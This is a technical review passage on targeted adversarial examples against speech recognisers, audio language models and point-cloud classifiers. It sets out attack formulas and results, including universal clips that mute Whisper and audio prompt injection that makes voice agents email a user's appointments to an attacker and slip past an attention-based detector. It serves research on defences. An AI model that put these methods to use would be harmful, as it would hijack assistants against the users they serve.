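# Targeted adversarial examples for speech recognition and 3D point clouds, and what they mean for safety-critical perception

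## What speech recognisers and point-cloud classifiers compute, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The alteration is usually small, often too small for a person to notice. Much of the early research dealt with images, but adversarial examples also exist for sound and three-dimensional measurements. A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text, and a slightly changed recording can make it output a sentence nobody spoke. A point cloud is a set of points in space that samples the surfaces of objects, and slight changes to it can make a model mistake a bottle for something else. Machines that act in the physical world use both kinds of input. Voice assistants carry out spoken commands, and many automated vehicles use laser scanners to find the cars and people around them.

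Research on attacks that force a model to give one chosen answer grew quickly in both fields in 2018. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made a speech recogniser transcribe phrases they had chosen. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) made a classifier give 3D shapes labels they had chosen. How far these results apply to a car or a voice-controlled device depends partly on what the models compute.

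### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers. At the rate common in speech research, the recorder measures the microphone signal 16,000 times a second and stores each sample as a signed 16-bit integer, a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Five seconds of speech is 80,000 numbers, and an attacker with the file can change every one of them.

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's open version of DeepSpeech, a recogniser that first cuts this list into frames, 50 per second. For each frame, it computes a compact description of the spectrum, which is how much energy the sound has at different frequencies. A recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one frame to the next, then gives a probability for each possible character in each frame. The possible characters are the letters a to z, the space, and a special blank symbol written ε.

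The fifty sets of probabilities a second must still be converted into text. People speak at different speeds, and the training data pair a recording with its transcript without marking which moment belongs to which letter. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) starts from this problem. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gets around it by collapsing a string of frame labels into text. It merges neighbouring repeats, then deletes the blanks. For example, if six frames have the labels a a b ε ε b, where ε is the blank, merging repeats leaves a b ε b, and deleting the blank leaves "abb". Without the blank between them, the two b's would have merged into one.

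Many strings of labels, called alignments, collapse to the same phrase. The probability of an alignment is the product of the probabilities of its labels in their frames. The probability of the phrase is the sum of its alignments' probabilities. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum, so it falls as the phrase becomes more likely. The number of alignments grows exponentially with the length of the recording, but dynamic programming computes the sum without listing them.

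Summing over alignments can change the output. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank (ε) 0.6. The text "a" has three alignments (a a, a ε and ε a), with a total probability of 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64. Empty text has only the alignment ε ε, at 0.36. But ε ε is the most likely single alignment, so a greedy decoder, which takes the most likely label in each frame, outputs nothing. A decoder that adds the probabilities of each text's alignments outputs "a". Practical systems approximate this second method with beam search, which follows many alignments at once. An attacker who tunes a recording to one decoder can therefore fail to produce the target text on another.

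CTC, one of several designs in use, predicts each frame's label independently of the others, as *CR-CTC* (2024) points out. The closely related transducer adds a network that takes into account the text already produced. Encoder-decoder recognisers do not use frame labels. The best known is OpenAI's Whisper, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Whisper takes sound in 30-second segments and computes a spectrum for each 25-millisecond window, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. An encoder turns these spectra into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

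*Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) puts the decoder's step in one formula:

P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, h, c)

This is the probability of the next token yᵢ, given the tokens already written, the encoded speech h and a few prompt tokens c, which specify, for instance, whether to transcribe or translate. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an audio-conditional language model. Its output depends on its own earlier tokens as well as on the sound, so one changed token can alter everything after it. The attacker's loss is simpler to write down than with CTC because there are no alignments to sum over. It is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the target's tokens, each given the target tokens before it.

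Researchers usually score transcripts by word error rate, the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference text. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of words. It also counts harmless differences of style as errors, so Radford and colleagues standardised the text before scoring. Word error rate is also limited as a measure of attacks, because plain noise can push it very high without producing any phrase the attacker wanted.

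### From laser pulses to the name of an object

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres and reflected off a surface 30 metres away. The sensor also records the direction in which it sent each pulse, and the direction and distance together determine a point in space.

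Xiang and colleagues represent a cloud of n such points as a table with n rows and three columns, for x, y and z. Unlike the pixels in a photograph, the points don't lie on a grid, their order has no meaning and their number can vary. An attacker can add points anywhere in space, but can't add pixels to an image of fixed size.

The lack of order is awkward for a neural network, because the n! possible orderings of the rows all describe the same object. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, solved this with a design that much of the later attack literature takes as its target. PointNet applies the same small network, h, to each point separately and gets K numbers, or features, per point; K was 1,024 in their tests of the design. For each feature it then keeps only the highest value that any point reaches:

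u = max over all points xᵢ of h(xᵢ)

The network takes the maximum of each feature over all the points, so u is a list of K numbers, which the final layers turn into a score for each class. Reordering the points does not change u. On ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed 3D models in 40 categories, a plain network that read the points in arbitrary order reached an accuracy of 24.2%, and sorting them first raised this to 45.0%. Averaging each feature over the points gave 83.8%, and taking the maximum gave 87.1%. The full PointNet, which adds components that align the shape, reached 89.2%.

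Several attacks depend on the fact that u keeps only the highest value of each feature. If one feature has its highest value, 3.2, at the tip of an aeroplane's wing, the lower values of that feature at other points do not affect u. Removing a point that holds the maximum on no feature therefore leaves the output unchanged. The points that do hold a maximum are called critical points, and there can be at most K of them. Qi and colleagues proved that adding points also leaves the output unchanged, as long as none of them exceeds a current maximum. When they plotted the critical points, the result looked something like the object's skeleton.

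This makes PointNet tolerant of accidental damage. Randomly deleting half the points lowered its accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. In a similar test, the accuracy of VoxNet, an older network that divides space into small cubes, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%. Random deletion mostly hits points that do not matter or that have a close neighbour with nearly the same features. But an attacker can compute which points are critical and shift those, or place a new point where many of its features exceed the current maximums, so robustness to missing data is poor evidence of robustness to an adversary.

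PointNet in this form is a classifier, which receives one isolated object and names it. A vehicle needs a detector, which has to find every object in a whole scene, draw a box around it and name it. Qi and colleagues also built a detector for furniture in scanned rooms, and its mean average precision, a score that requires both the right name and a well-placed box, was 24.2%. This figure is not comparable with classification accuracy, but it gives an idea of how much harder detection is, even without an attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) observes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that image detectors are also harder to fool than classifiers, because the attacker has to defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes. A success rate against a single-object classifier is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate against a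 car's detector.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The paper showed that hardly visible changes to an image could make a network misclassify it, but that these changes had to be calculated. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, left handwritten digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. Calculated changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Deliberate evasion is older than deep learning, though, and NIST traces adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004.

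The change to the input is called the perturbation, written δ, so the altered input is x' = x + δ. (This notation does not fit attacks that add points to a cloud, where x' simply stands for the new cloud.) An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, a targeted attack only if the model gives the particular output the attacker chose. The difference is large for speech. Carlini and Wagner remark that turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an attacker, and they count a success only when the transcript matches the target phrase exactly. With 26 letters and a space, about 4 × 10²⁸ texts of 20 characters are possible, so chance alone will almost never produce the target. A point-cloud classifier with 40 categories has only 39 possible wrong answers. In driving, an untargeted error may be all the attacker needs, since a car that brakes for pedestrians could fail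 to brake if its software mistakes a pedestrian for either a bush or a lamp post. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal, so its meaning depends on the goal each study sets.

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model as well as in the attacker's goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and hence its gradients. This is a strong assumption, which NIST justifies as a test against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the access of an ordinary user, who submits inputs and sees either the model's confidence scores or only its final answer. Some attackers fall in between, such as one who knows the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker without access to the model can also build the example on a substitute and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works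 on the real model. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples transferred between small digit classifiers at rates from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

Attacks also differ in how the input reaches the model. In a digital attack, the model receives the altered file or table of coordinates directly. In a physical attack, the alteration reaches the model through a sensor. For example, a loudspeaker plays the sound over the air to a microphone, or a LiDAR scans a real object or detects an attacker's laser. Echoes, background noise, distance and the sensor's processing alter the perturbation before the model receives it. A digital white-box attack is therefore the easiest case for the attacker, who has full knowledge of the model and avoids these distortions. Carlini and Wagner worked in this setting.

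### The problem the attacker solves

Most attacks in either field are variations on one optimisation problem:

minimise over x':  D(x, x') + c · loss(f(x'), t)

Here x is the original input, x' is the altered one, and D measures the distance between them. f is the model, and t is the target phrase or class. The loss is small when the model's output is close to t, and the positive number c sets how much weight reaching the target gets relative to keeping the change small.

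The attacker wants the smallest change that makes the model's answer equal t. An answer either equals t or does not, so this condition gives a search no guidance until it succeeds. The formula therefore replaces the condition with a loss that falls gradually as the target becomes more likely. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes this standard remedy, which Szegedy and colleagues had already used. For CTC recognisers, the CTC loss can be used. For classifiers, a common choice is the margin by which the highest-scoring other class leads the target, cut off at zero once the target is ahead so that the optimiser does not add distortion just to widen the target's lead.

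If c is too small, the input barely changes, and if it is too large, the optimiser reaches the target with a bigger change than it needed. In the 2016 tests on handwritten digits, attacks rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the larger values caused more distortion. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that works. Some papers, including that of Xiang and colleagues, put the weight on D instead, which expresses the same trade-off, except that a larger weight favours a smaller perturbation. Others set a maximum size for the perturbation and minimise the loss within that limit.

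Gradients make the problem tractable. During training, backpropagation computes how a tiny change in each of the model's parameters would affect the loss, and the training program adjusts the parameters accordingly. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the effect of changing the input instead. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the answer for all 80,000 samples of a five-second recording. The attacker moves each sample slightly in the direction that lowers the total, then repeats, often thousands of times. For speech, the gradient has to reach the raw samples, so Carlini and Wagner differentiated through the computation of the spectrum as well as through the network. Without access to gradients, an attacker would have to change the samples one at a time and query the model after each change, or find an estimate that takes fewer queries.

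Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large effect. Suppose the target's score depends about equally strongly on n inputs, and the attacker may change each by at most ε. If every change pushes the score the same way, the total effect grows in proportion to n, whereas changes with random signs mostly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of n. For one second of audio, with n = 16,000, the coordinated change is about 126 times as effective as random noise of the same size. Real networks are not linear, but Carlini and Wagner found that the target's score rose almost linearly between an original image and its adversarial version.

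Gradient descent can get stuck, so a failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists. D also only approximates how different two inputs seem to a person. For images and sound, it may be the largest change to any single value or the Euclidean length of δ. For a cloud with added points, it may be the distance from each new point to the nearest original point. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure matches perceived similarity perfectly.

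### What each kind of study can settle

A digital white-box experiment can show that an adversarial example exists for a given model and how small the perturbation can be. Tests with listeners and viewers are needed to find out whether a person would hear or see the perturbation, because a low D does not guarantee that it is inaudible or invisible. Black-box attacks show whether an outsider could find the perturbation and how many queries that would take. Trials with real loudspeakers, microphones and LiDAR sensors measure how much of the perturbation remains after passing through the air and the sensor.

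A perturbation that survives all this still produces only a wrong transcript or a wrong box. Other sensors and later frames may correct the error, so finding out whether it changes what the car does requires testing the whole driving system, in simulation or on a moving vehicle. Trials of defences test whether a protected model resists attack, but they are weak evidence unless the attack is adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. Defensive distillation, a method for protecting image classifiers, had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then broke it on every image they tried.

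Only records from deployed products can show what attackers actually do, and they may prefer cruder methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

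## Laboratory attacks on speech recognition with full access to the model

In 2017, an attacker with full access to a speech recogniser could cause errors in its transcript but could not yet make it output a chosen sentence. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) attacked a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2, with two convolutional layers, seven recurrent layers and a CTC loss. Without an attack, its word error rate was 12% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings that several later studies also use.

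Cisse and colleagues wanted to raise the word error rate itself. A tiny change to the sound usually changes no word at all, so this rate gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The CTC loss does have a gradient, but there is no known guarantee that raising it also raises the word error rate. Their alternative, a loss they named Houdini, multiplies a smooth term by the error rate:

P(g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

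Here y is the correct text, ŷ is the text the recogniser currently outputs, and g is the network's score for a text, summed over all its alignments. γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and ℓ is the word error rate of ŷ relative to y. The probability changes smoothly with the scores, so it provides a gradient, which ℓ scales. When the network scores ŷ far above y, the probability approaches 1 and the product approaches ℓ.

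This worked well for causing errors of any kind. On 2,620 LibriSpeech recordings, with the smallest perturbations tested, the word error rate under Houdini was 2.3 times that under an attack using the CTC loss. Targeted attacks, in which y is the attacker's phrase, were much less successful. One speaker said "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", the target was the similar-sounding "a green thank saint frenzier", and the recogniser's output was "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different from the original, the output was wrong but often no closer to the target. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder on speech than on images.

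### From any recording to any phrase

Carlini and Wagner removed this restriction a year later. They measured the loudness of a perturbation relative to the recording, using the largest sample of each:

dBₓ(δ) = 20·log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20·log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

The result is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the recording. A value of −31 dB means a ratio of 10^(−31/20), or about 0.028, so the largest change to any sample is about 2.8% of the recording's peak amplitude. The measure depends only on the two peaks, so one loud word in a recording gives a low figure even if the perturbation stands out in the pauses.

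Minimising this measure directly did not work well. It depends on only one sample of δ at a time, so when the optimiser reduces the largest change, another sample becomes the largest, and the search tends to oscillate without settling. Carlini and Wagner instead minimised the sum of squared changes, to which every sample contributes, and turned the decibel measure into an upper bound τ:

minimise over δ:  |δ|² + c · CTC-loss(f(x + δ), t),  with dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

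Carlini and Wagner started with a large τ. Each time the search found a perturbation that produced the target t, they lowered τ and continued from there, until they found no further solution. Earlier researchers who built hidden voice commands had struggled to optimise through the spectrum computation and had built their sounds one frame at a time. Carlini and Wagner computed gradients through this step to the raw samples, so they could adjust the entire recording at once. One example took up to 5,000 steps, or about an hour on a single consumer graphics card. Running ten at once reduced this to a few minutes each.

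Minimising the CTC loss can add unnecessary distortion to an adversarial example. The loss reaches zero only when the network gives the target phrase a probability of 1, but the decoder outputs the phrase as soon as it is more likely than any other. Suppose the target is "open" and the recogniser already outputs "opel". The optimiser needs to change only the last letter, but it can also lower the loss by distorting the audio further to make the o, p and e more probable.

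Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage, which applies the margin loss familiar from classifiers to the character in each frame:

ℓᵢ = max(best other character − target character, 0)

The two terms are the network's scores in frame i. The published formula reverses them, evidently by mistake. If the target character scores 3 and the highest-scoring other character scores 5, the loss is 2. Once the target character has the highest score, the loss is 0.

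To use this loss, the attacker has to know which character belongs in which frame. Trying every alignment would take far too long, so Carlini and Wagner ran the CTC attack first and took the most likely character in each frame of the result. They kept this alignment fixed and searched for a quieter perturbation, starting from the one the CTC attack had found. They also replaced the single weight c with a weight cᵢ for each position, because some characters are harder to produce than others. A single weight has to be large enough for the hardest character, so it is larger than necessary for the others.

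They tested the attack on the first 100 test clips of Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of speech recordings, with ten randomly chosen wrong phrases as targets for each clip. The CTC attack produced the exact target phrase in every case. The other rows in the table come from the second stage and from harder or easier tasks.

| Task | Mean distortion | Share of peak amplitude |
|---|---|---|
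| Speech to a random phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Speech to a random phrase, loss for each character | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Speech to text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Classical music to a phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to an empty transcript | below −45 dB | below 0.6% |

The perturbations averaged −31 dB relative to the original audio, with a 95% interval from −45 dB to −15 dB. At −15 dB, the perturbation's peak amplitude is 18% of the original audio's. Each extra character in the target phrase added about 0.1 dB.

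The improved examples, at −38 dB, work reliably only with greedy decoding. With beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original phrase, but it did not match the target exactly.

DeepSpeech can write at most 50 characters a second, because it outputs at most one character per frame. At that rate, the target phrase has only one possible alignment with the frames, so the attacker has to force the output of every frame. Carlini and Wagner also attacked five-second clips of music without speech, which took 20,000 steps. Silence was by far the easiest target, because removing sounds takes less distortion than creating them. This also helps to explain why long recordings were easier to attack than short ones, since the attacker can suppress the unwanted sounds and keep those that resemble the target.

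### Why one step fails and slight noise is enough to undo the attack

For images, an attacker can often succeed with a single step. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. This works if the network is close to linear, because the gradient then changes little away from the starting point.

Carlini and Wagner could not make DeepSpeech output target phrases with the single-step fast gradient sign method. They compared the CTC loss along two straight lines from the same recording, one in the direction given by this method and one towards an adversarial example they had already found. The loss fell faster at first in the gradient direction but soon levelled off. Towards the adversarial example, it kept falling until it dropped below 10, where the target phrase appeared. They attribute the difference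 to the spectral features and to the recurrent network, which applies its non-linear step repeatedly. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each small step, so it can change direction as the loss surface curves. A single step was enough to cause untargeted errors, but iterative attacks caused them with less distortion.

The basic examples are also fragile. Carlini and Wagner lowered τ until the target phrase scored only slightly higher than the alternatives, so almost any further change to the sound can alter the transcript. Random noise too weak to affect the transcript of an ordinary recording stopped the model from transcribing the target phrase.

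An attacker can make examples that survive such changes, but the perturbation has to be louder. To withstand random noise at −30 dB, Carlini and Wagner optimised an example over many random draws of the noise (expectation over transformation) and aimed for a wider lead for the target output over its alternatives. This raised the distortion by about 10 dB, roughly three times the amplitude. Surviving MP3 compression took about 15 dB more distortion than the basic attack. Compression includes rounding, which has no useful gradient, so they computed the gradients as if compression left the sound unchanged. The individual steps were probably inaccurate, but the errors averaged out enough for the attack to succeed. These increases bring the perturbation from an average of −31 dB to about 9% of peak amplitude for noise and 16% for MP3. None of the examples in the paper worked over the air.

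### Chosen transcripts from Whisper

DeepSpeech is now an old design. Whisper was trained on far more varied recordings and handles background noise much better, which might suggest that it would also resist adversarial examples. White-box access to Whisper is a realistic assumption, because anyone can download its parameters.

*There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) tested Whisper models against both random noise and adversarial perturbations. It measured a perturbation by the signal-to-noise ratio, 20·log₁₀(|x|/|δ|), which compares the overall strength of the speech x and the perturbation δ instead of their peaks, and rises as the perturbation gets quieter. At 40 dB, the perturbation has 1% of the speech's average amplitude. Untargeted attacks at this level on 75 LibriSpeech clips raised the largest model's word error rate from 1.6% to 34.1%. White noise as strong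 as the speech, with 100 times the amplitude of the perturbation, raised it only to 32.6%. An older recogniser trained on LibriSpeech alone did much worse than Whisper in white noise, but about as well as a Whisper model of similar size under attack. Training on large amounts of varied audio had made Whisper robust to random noise but not to adversarial perturbations.

Olivier and Raj adapted Carlini and Wagner's method for targeted attacks on Whisper. It worked poorly at first because the first token of the transcript was the hardest to change, and they solved this by doubling that token's weight in the loss. They attacked 17 LibriSpeech clips with the target "OK Google, browse to evil.com" and required an exact match. Each attack ran for up to 2,000 steps, which took about 25 minutes on the medium-sized model.

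| Whisper size | English-only model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| tiny | 94.1% at 41.3 dB | 82.3% at 36.6 dB |
| base | 100% at 38.7 dB | 76.5% at 35.1 dB |
| small | 82.4% at 40.0 dB | 52.9% at 32.0 dB |
| medium | 76.5% at 40.5 dB | 64.7% at 29.5 dB |
| large | no such model | 82.4% at 26.6 dB |

With 17 clips, a single success changes a rate by about six percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. The loudness of the perturbations varied more clearly with model size. The signal-to-noise ratio fell by 10 dB from the smallest multilingual model to the largest, so the perturbation needed about three times the amplitude relative to the speech. Olivier and Raj say they counted an attack as successful only above 30 dB, but the average ratios for the medium and large multilingual models are below that, so the published success rates for these two models cannot follow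 that rule. Whisper is somewhat harder to attack than DeepSpeech was, but most attempts still succeeded.

The multilingual models can also be attacked through the language classifier they run before transcribing, which is much easier to steer than a whole transcript because it chooses from a fixed list. Olivier and Raj made the medium model choose the wrong language with only 30 steps at 45 dB. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which make up little of Whisper's training data, the word error rate rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a meaningless mixture of the true and the false language. For Italian and English, the rate rose by 16 to 60 percentage points. A single perturbation, computed from 70 sentences and added to every recording, raised the rate by 20 to 40 points in all the languages they tested.

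### One sound that silences any speaker

The attacks on whole transcripts need a new optimisation for each recording, so they can't be used on live speech. Carlini and Wagner left open whether one universal perturbation could work on any recording. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presented such a perturbation for the easiest target, an empty transcript.

Whisper finishes a transcript by producing a special end marker. If this marker is the first token, the transcript is empty. Raina and colleagues searched for a short clip a that makes this happen when it comes before any speech recording x:

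maximise over a:  Σ log P(first token = end marker | a followed by x)

The sum is over the 2,864 LibriSpeech utterances used for training. The clip lasts 0.64 seconds, and its samples stay within 2% of the maximum amplitude. The attack doesn't alter the speech, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the person will say.

They computed a separate clip for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, and tested it on 2,939 other LibriSpeech utterances. The clips silenced the models completely in 97.8% to 99.7% of cases, while random clips of the same kind had no effect. The attack failed mainly on long recordings. For the medium model, transcripts made without the clip averaged 43 words where the attack failed and 17 where it succeeded. Even in the failures, the clip cut the average to 25 words. A gradient analysis supports the idea that the clip overrides the speech. When the attack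 succeeded, the model's first token was far more sensitive to changes in the clip than in the speech, and when it failed, the reverse was true.

The clips also silenced between 92.4% and 100% of utterances in other English speech, drawn from TED talks, BBC broadcasts and short recordings by volunteers. They were less reliable when Raina and colleagues set the multilingual models to translate into English instead of transcribing. They still silenced the tiny model in at least 94% of cases, but they silenced the medium model in only 10.5% of French recordings and 50.7% of German ones. A clip trained on one Whisper model is also unlikely to work on another without special training. An attacker therefore has to know which model is in use and for what task.

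The clip can be quieter than Raina and colleagues made it, at least for small models. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested the English-only tiny and small models on TED talks. When they cut the clip's maximum amplitude to a quarter of the original, or 0.5% of full scale, it still silenced the tiny model in 80.4% of cases and the small model in 94.8%. It also still worked when they shortened it to about 0.4 seconds.

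Wong and Shen proposed extending the muting attack to partial suppression, which accepts a transcript that breaks off after a few words. Their attack raises the probability of the end marker over the first few tokens instead of only the first. They call the evidence for it promising, but their figures are inconsistent. In one table, 99.5% of the small model's transcripts are empty, yet their average length is the same as without an attack. In another, only 22.5% are empty. The optimisation for this model had not converged, and most experiments ran only once. A low-pass filter weakened the original muting attack on the tiny model most when it removed frequencies above 6.5 to 7 kHz. Wong and Shen did not test the filter against an attacker who knew about it.

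### Steering a speech-language model through its encoder

Many newer systems do more than transcribe speech. A speech-language model takes sound as input and answers it or acts on it. An encoder turns the sound into vectors, which a language model processes together with any text in the prompt. Companies often reuse a public encoder, such as Whisper's, even when they keep the language model secret.

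Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) asked in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* whether access to the encoder is enough to attack an audio language model. Their attacker has access to the encoder's parameters and gradients but not the language model's, so the attack is only partly white-box. They tested it on Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters that uses the encoder of Whisper large-v3.

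They first generated a spoken version of the command they wanted, such as "Unlock the door", and passed it through the encoder to get a target sequence of vectors. Then they looked for one perturbation δ that brings the encoder's output for any recording close to this sequence:

minimise over δ:  average over recordings and frames of (1 − cos(E(x + δ)ₜ, Hₜ)),  with max |δᵢ| ≤ 0.02

E(x + δ)ₜ is the encoder's vector for the altered recording in frame t, and Hₜ is the corresponding vector for the spoken command. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. If the match is good enough in every frame, the language model receives nearly the same input as it would if someone had spoken the command. The attacker does not have to specify the output text in the loss or compute a gradient through the language model.

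Ziv and colleagues trained a separate perturbation for each of three targets: "Hey Qwen", "Unlock the door" and "I will delete your data". They tested each perturbation on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections that the optimisation had not used: harder LibriSpeech passages, telephone-style speech with American, British and Australian accents, and single words lasting one second. They counted an attack as successful if the model's output matched the target exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. Averaged over the collections, success rates for the three targets ranged from 72.8% to 92.6%. The experiment shows control over the model's text output, but no door or other device was connected to it.

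This result goes well beyond the muting attack because a single perturbation made the model transcribe speech as a particular phrase, even for speakers not used to optimise the perturbation. But the attacker here adds sound throughout the recording, whereas Raina and colleagues needed only 0.64 seconds of sound before it. A perturbation at the limit of 2% of full scale can also be large relative to quiet speech, so the limit alone does not make it inaudible.

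### When the target is an action

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that targets the model's behaviour rather than the transcript. In the scenario, a user gives an assistant a recording, such as a meeting to summarise or music to identify. The attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and has altered the recording, but does not know what the user will ask and cannot change the question. The attack is a form of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in data take control of a language model.

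The AudioHijack method makes the model begin its reply with words the attacker has chosen. One target starts with "OK, search for", and another is the exact code that tells the software to download a file. A language model continues from its own earlier words, so after such a beginning it tends to carry out the action as though the user had requested it.

Three obstacles made this harder than attacking a recogniser. One was that some models convert sound into discrete tokens by picking the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, a choice that has no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues kept this choice when they ran the model forwards but computed the gradient from a smooth weighted mixture of all the entries. This technique, Gumbel-Softmax sampling, lets the optimiser estimate how changing the sound would affect the choice of token.

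The attacker also does not know what the user will ask, and an example that worked with one question often failed with others. The model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token, may explain why. In failed attacks, the question received more attention than the recording. Chen and colleagues therefore optimised each example over 100 different questions and added a penalty when attention on the recording fell below a set level. In an ablation on Voxtral-Mini, a small model from Mistral AI, examples optimised for one question without the penalty had success rates of 18% to 65% on new questions, depending on the behaviour. With many questions, the rates were above 77%. The penalty added 1 to 14 percentage points to the success rates of attacks trained on many questions.

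To hide the change, they passed each 0.2-second piece of the recording through a short filter that imitates the echoes of a room, and optimised the filters instead of adding a perturbation to the sound. The altered recording had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 dB, compared with 22 to 27 dB for the better of two additive methods. But they measured the filtered recording against a version of the original that already had an ordinary echo, so the 29 dB figure leaves out the echo itself. They did not test the recordings on human listeners.

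The main experiment covered 13 open speech-language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio, GLM-4-Voice and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. The attacker tried to make the model reply that it heard nothing, refuse the request, state a falsehood, pass on a phishing link or adopt a persona. For ten target sentences, Chen and colleagues altered 15-second recordings and tested them with 100 new questions per model. Averaged over the models, the target sentence appeared in 89% to 95% of replies, depending on the behaviour, and three other language models classified 84% to 94% of replies as showing the intended behaviour.

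SpeechGPT was the exception, and showed the intended behaviour in only 15% to 42% of replies. It represents sound with 1,000 tokens, while the other two models that work entirely with sound tokens have more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues suspect that the small set leaves the optimiser too few ways to change the input. If so, the protection is an unintended effect of the coarse encoding.

Chen and colleagues also tested the three models that can operate other software, giving them tools for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending email. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the right tool, in valid form and with the right details. Attacks that called for a single action succeeded in 78% to 100% of attempts. The hardest target was to list the user's appointments and then email them to the attacker. This worked in 95% of attempts on Ultravox-v5,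 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user for confirmation before sending.

The attack's success depends on how much sound the attacker controls. With ten seconds of altered speech, the attack on Voxtral-Mini succeeded at least 75% of the time for every behaviour. With 7.5 seconds, the success rate fell as low as 63%. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of a longer recording to try to make Gemma-3n, the smallest model, respond that it heard nothing. This succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute recording and 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the success rate to 89%.

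Chen and colleagues also sent examples made on the open models to three commercial voice agents through their programming interfaces. Two, one on Microsoft Azure and one from Mistral AI, are closely related to open models that the researchers had attacked, and the intended behaviour occurred in 52% to 98% of attempts. On Mistral's larger Voxtral-Small, which shares the encoder of Voxtral-Mini but has a different language model, the range was 14% to 65%. For unauthorised use of tools, the rates on the three agents were 58%, 65% and 41%. Chen and colleagues used only examples that had already worked on the open model, so these figures are not success rates for a fresh attack. The agents also received the sound as files, and the researchers had defined the tools themselves.

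Simple countermeasures had little effect. A prompt that warned Voxtral-Mini about injected instructions and included examples lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most behaviours. When Chen and colleagues had the model check its own replies for signs of injection, it flagged 28% of the attacks and 4% of harmless replies. Comparing the model's outputs before and after compressing or filtering the sound barely distinguished altered recordings from clean ones.

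A detector that used the attention weights worked much better, catching 93% of the attacks, with 98% of its alarms correct. The penalty that makes the attack work with unknown questions also leaves a recognisable pattern, because it draws unusual attention to the recording. But an attacker who knows about the detector can weaken the penalty. When Chen and colleagues did this, the detector caught only 69% of the attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

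## Laboratory attacks on point-cloud classifiers with full access to the model

An attacker can shift, add or remove points in a point cloud. Adding or removing points changes the size of the input, so the usual measures of perturbation size for images and sound, which compare two inputs entry by entry, no longer apply. New points can also be placed anywhere, which gives the attacker far more possibilities to search. Against PointNet, the attacker can use the critical points to narrow this search.

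### How one point can change the answer

Suppose a cloud has four points, and PointNet computes only two features for each.

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

PointNet keeps the highest value in each column, so the pooled vector is u = (4, 3). Point A supplies the 4 and point B the 3. Suppose also that the final layers give "table" a score of u₁ and "lamp" a score of u₂ + 0.8. PointNet then classifies the object as a table, because "table" scores 4 and "lamp" scores 3.8.

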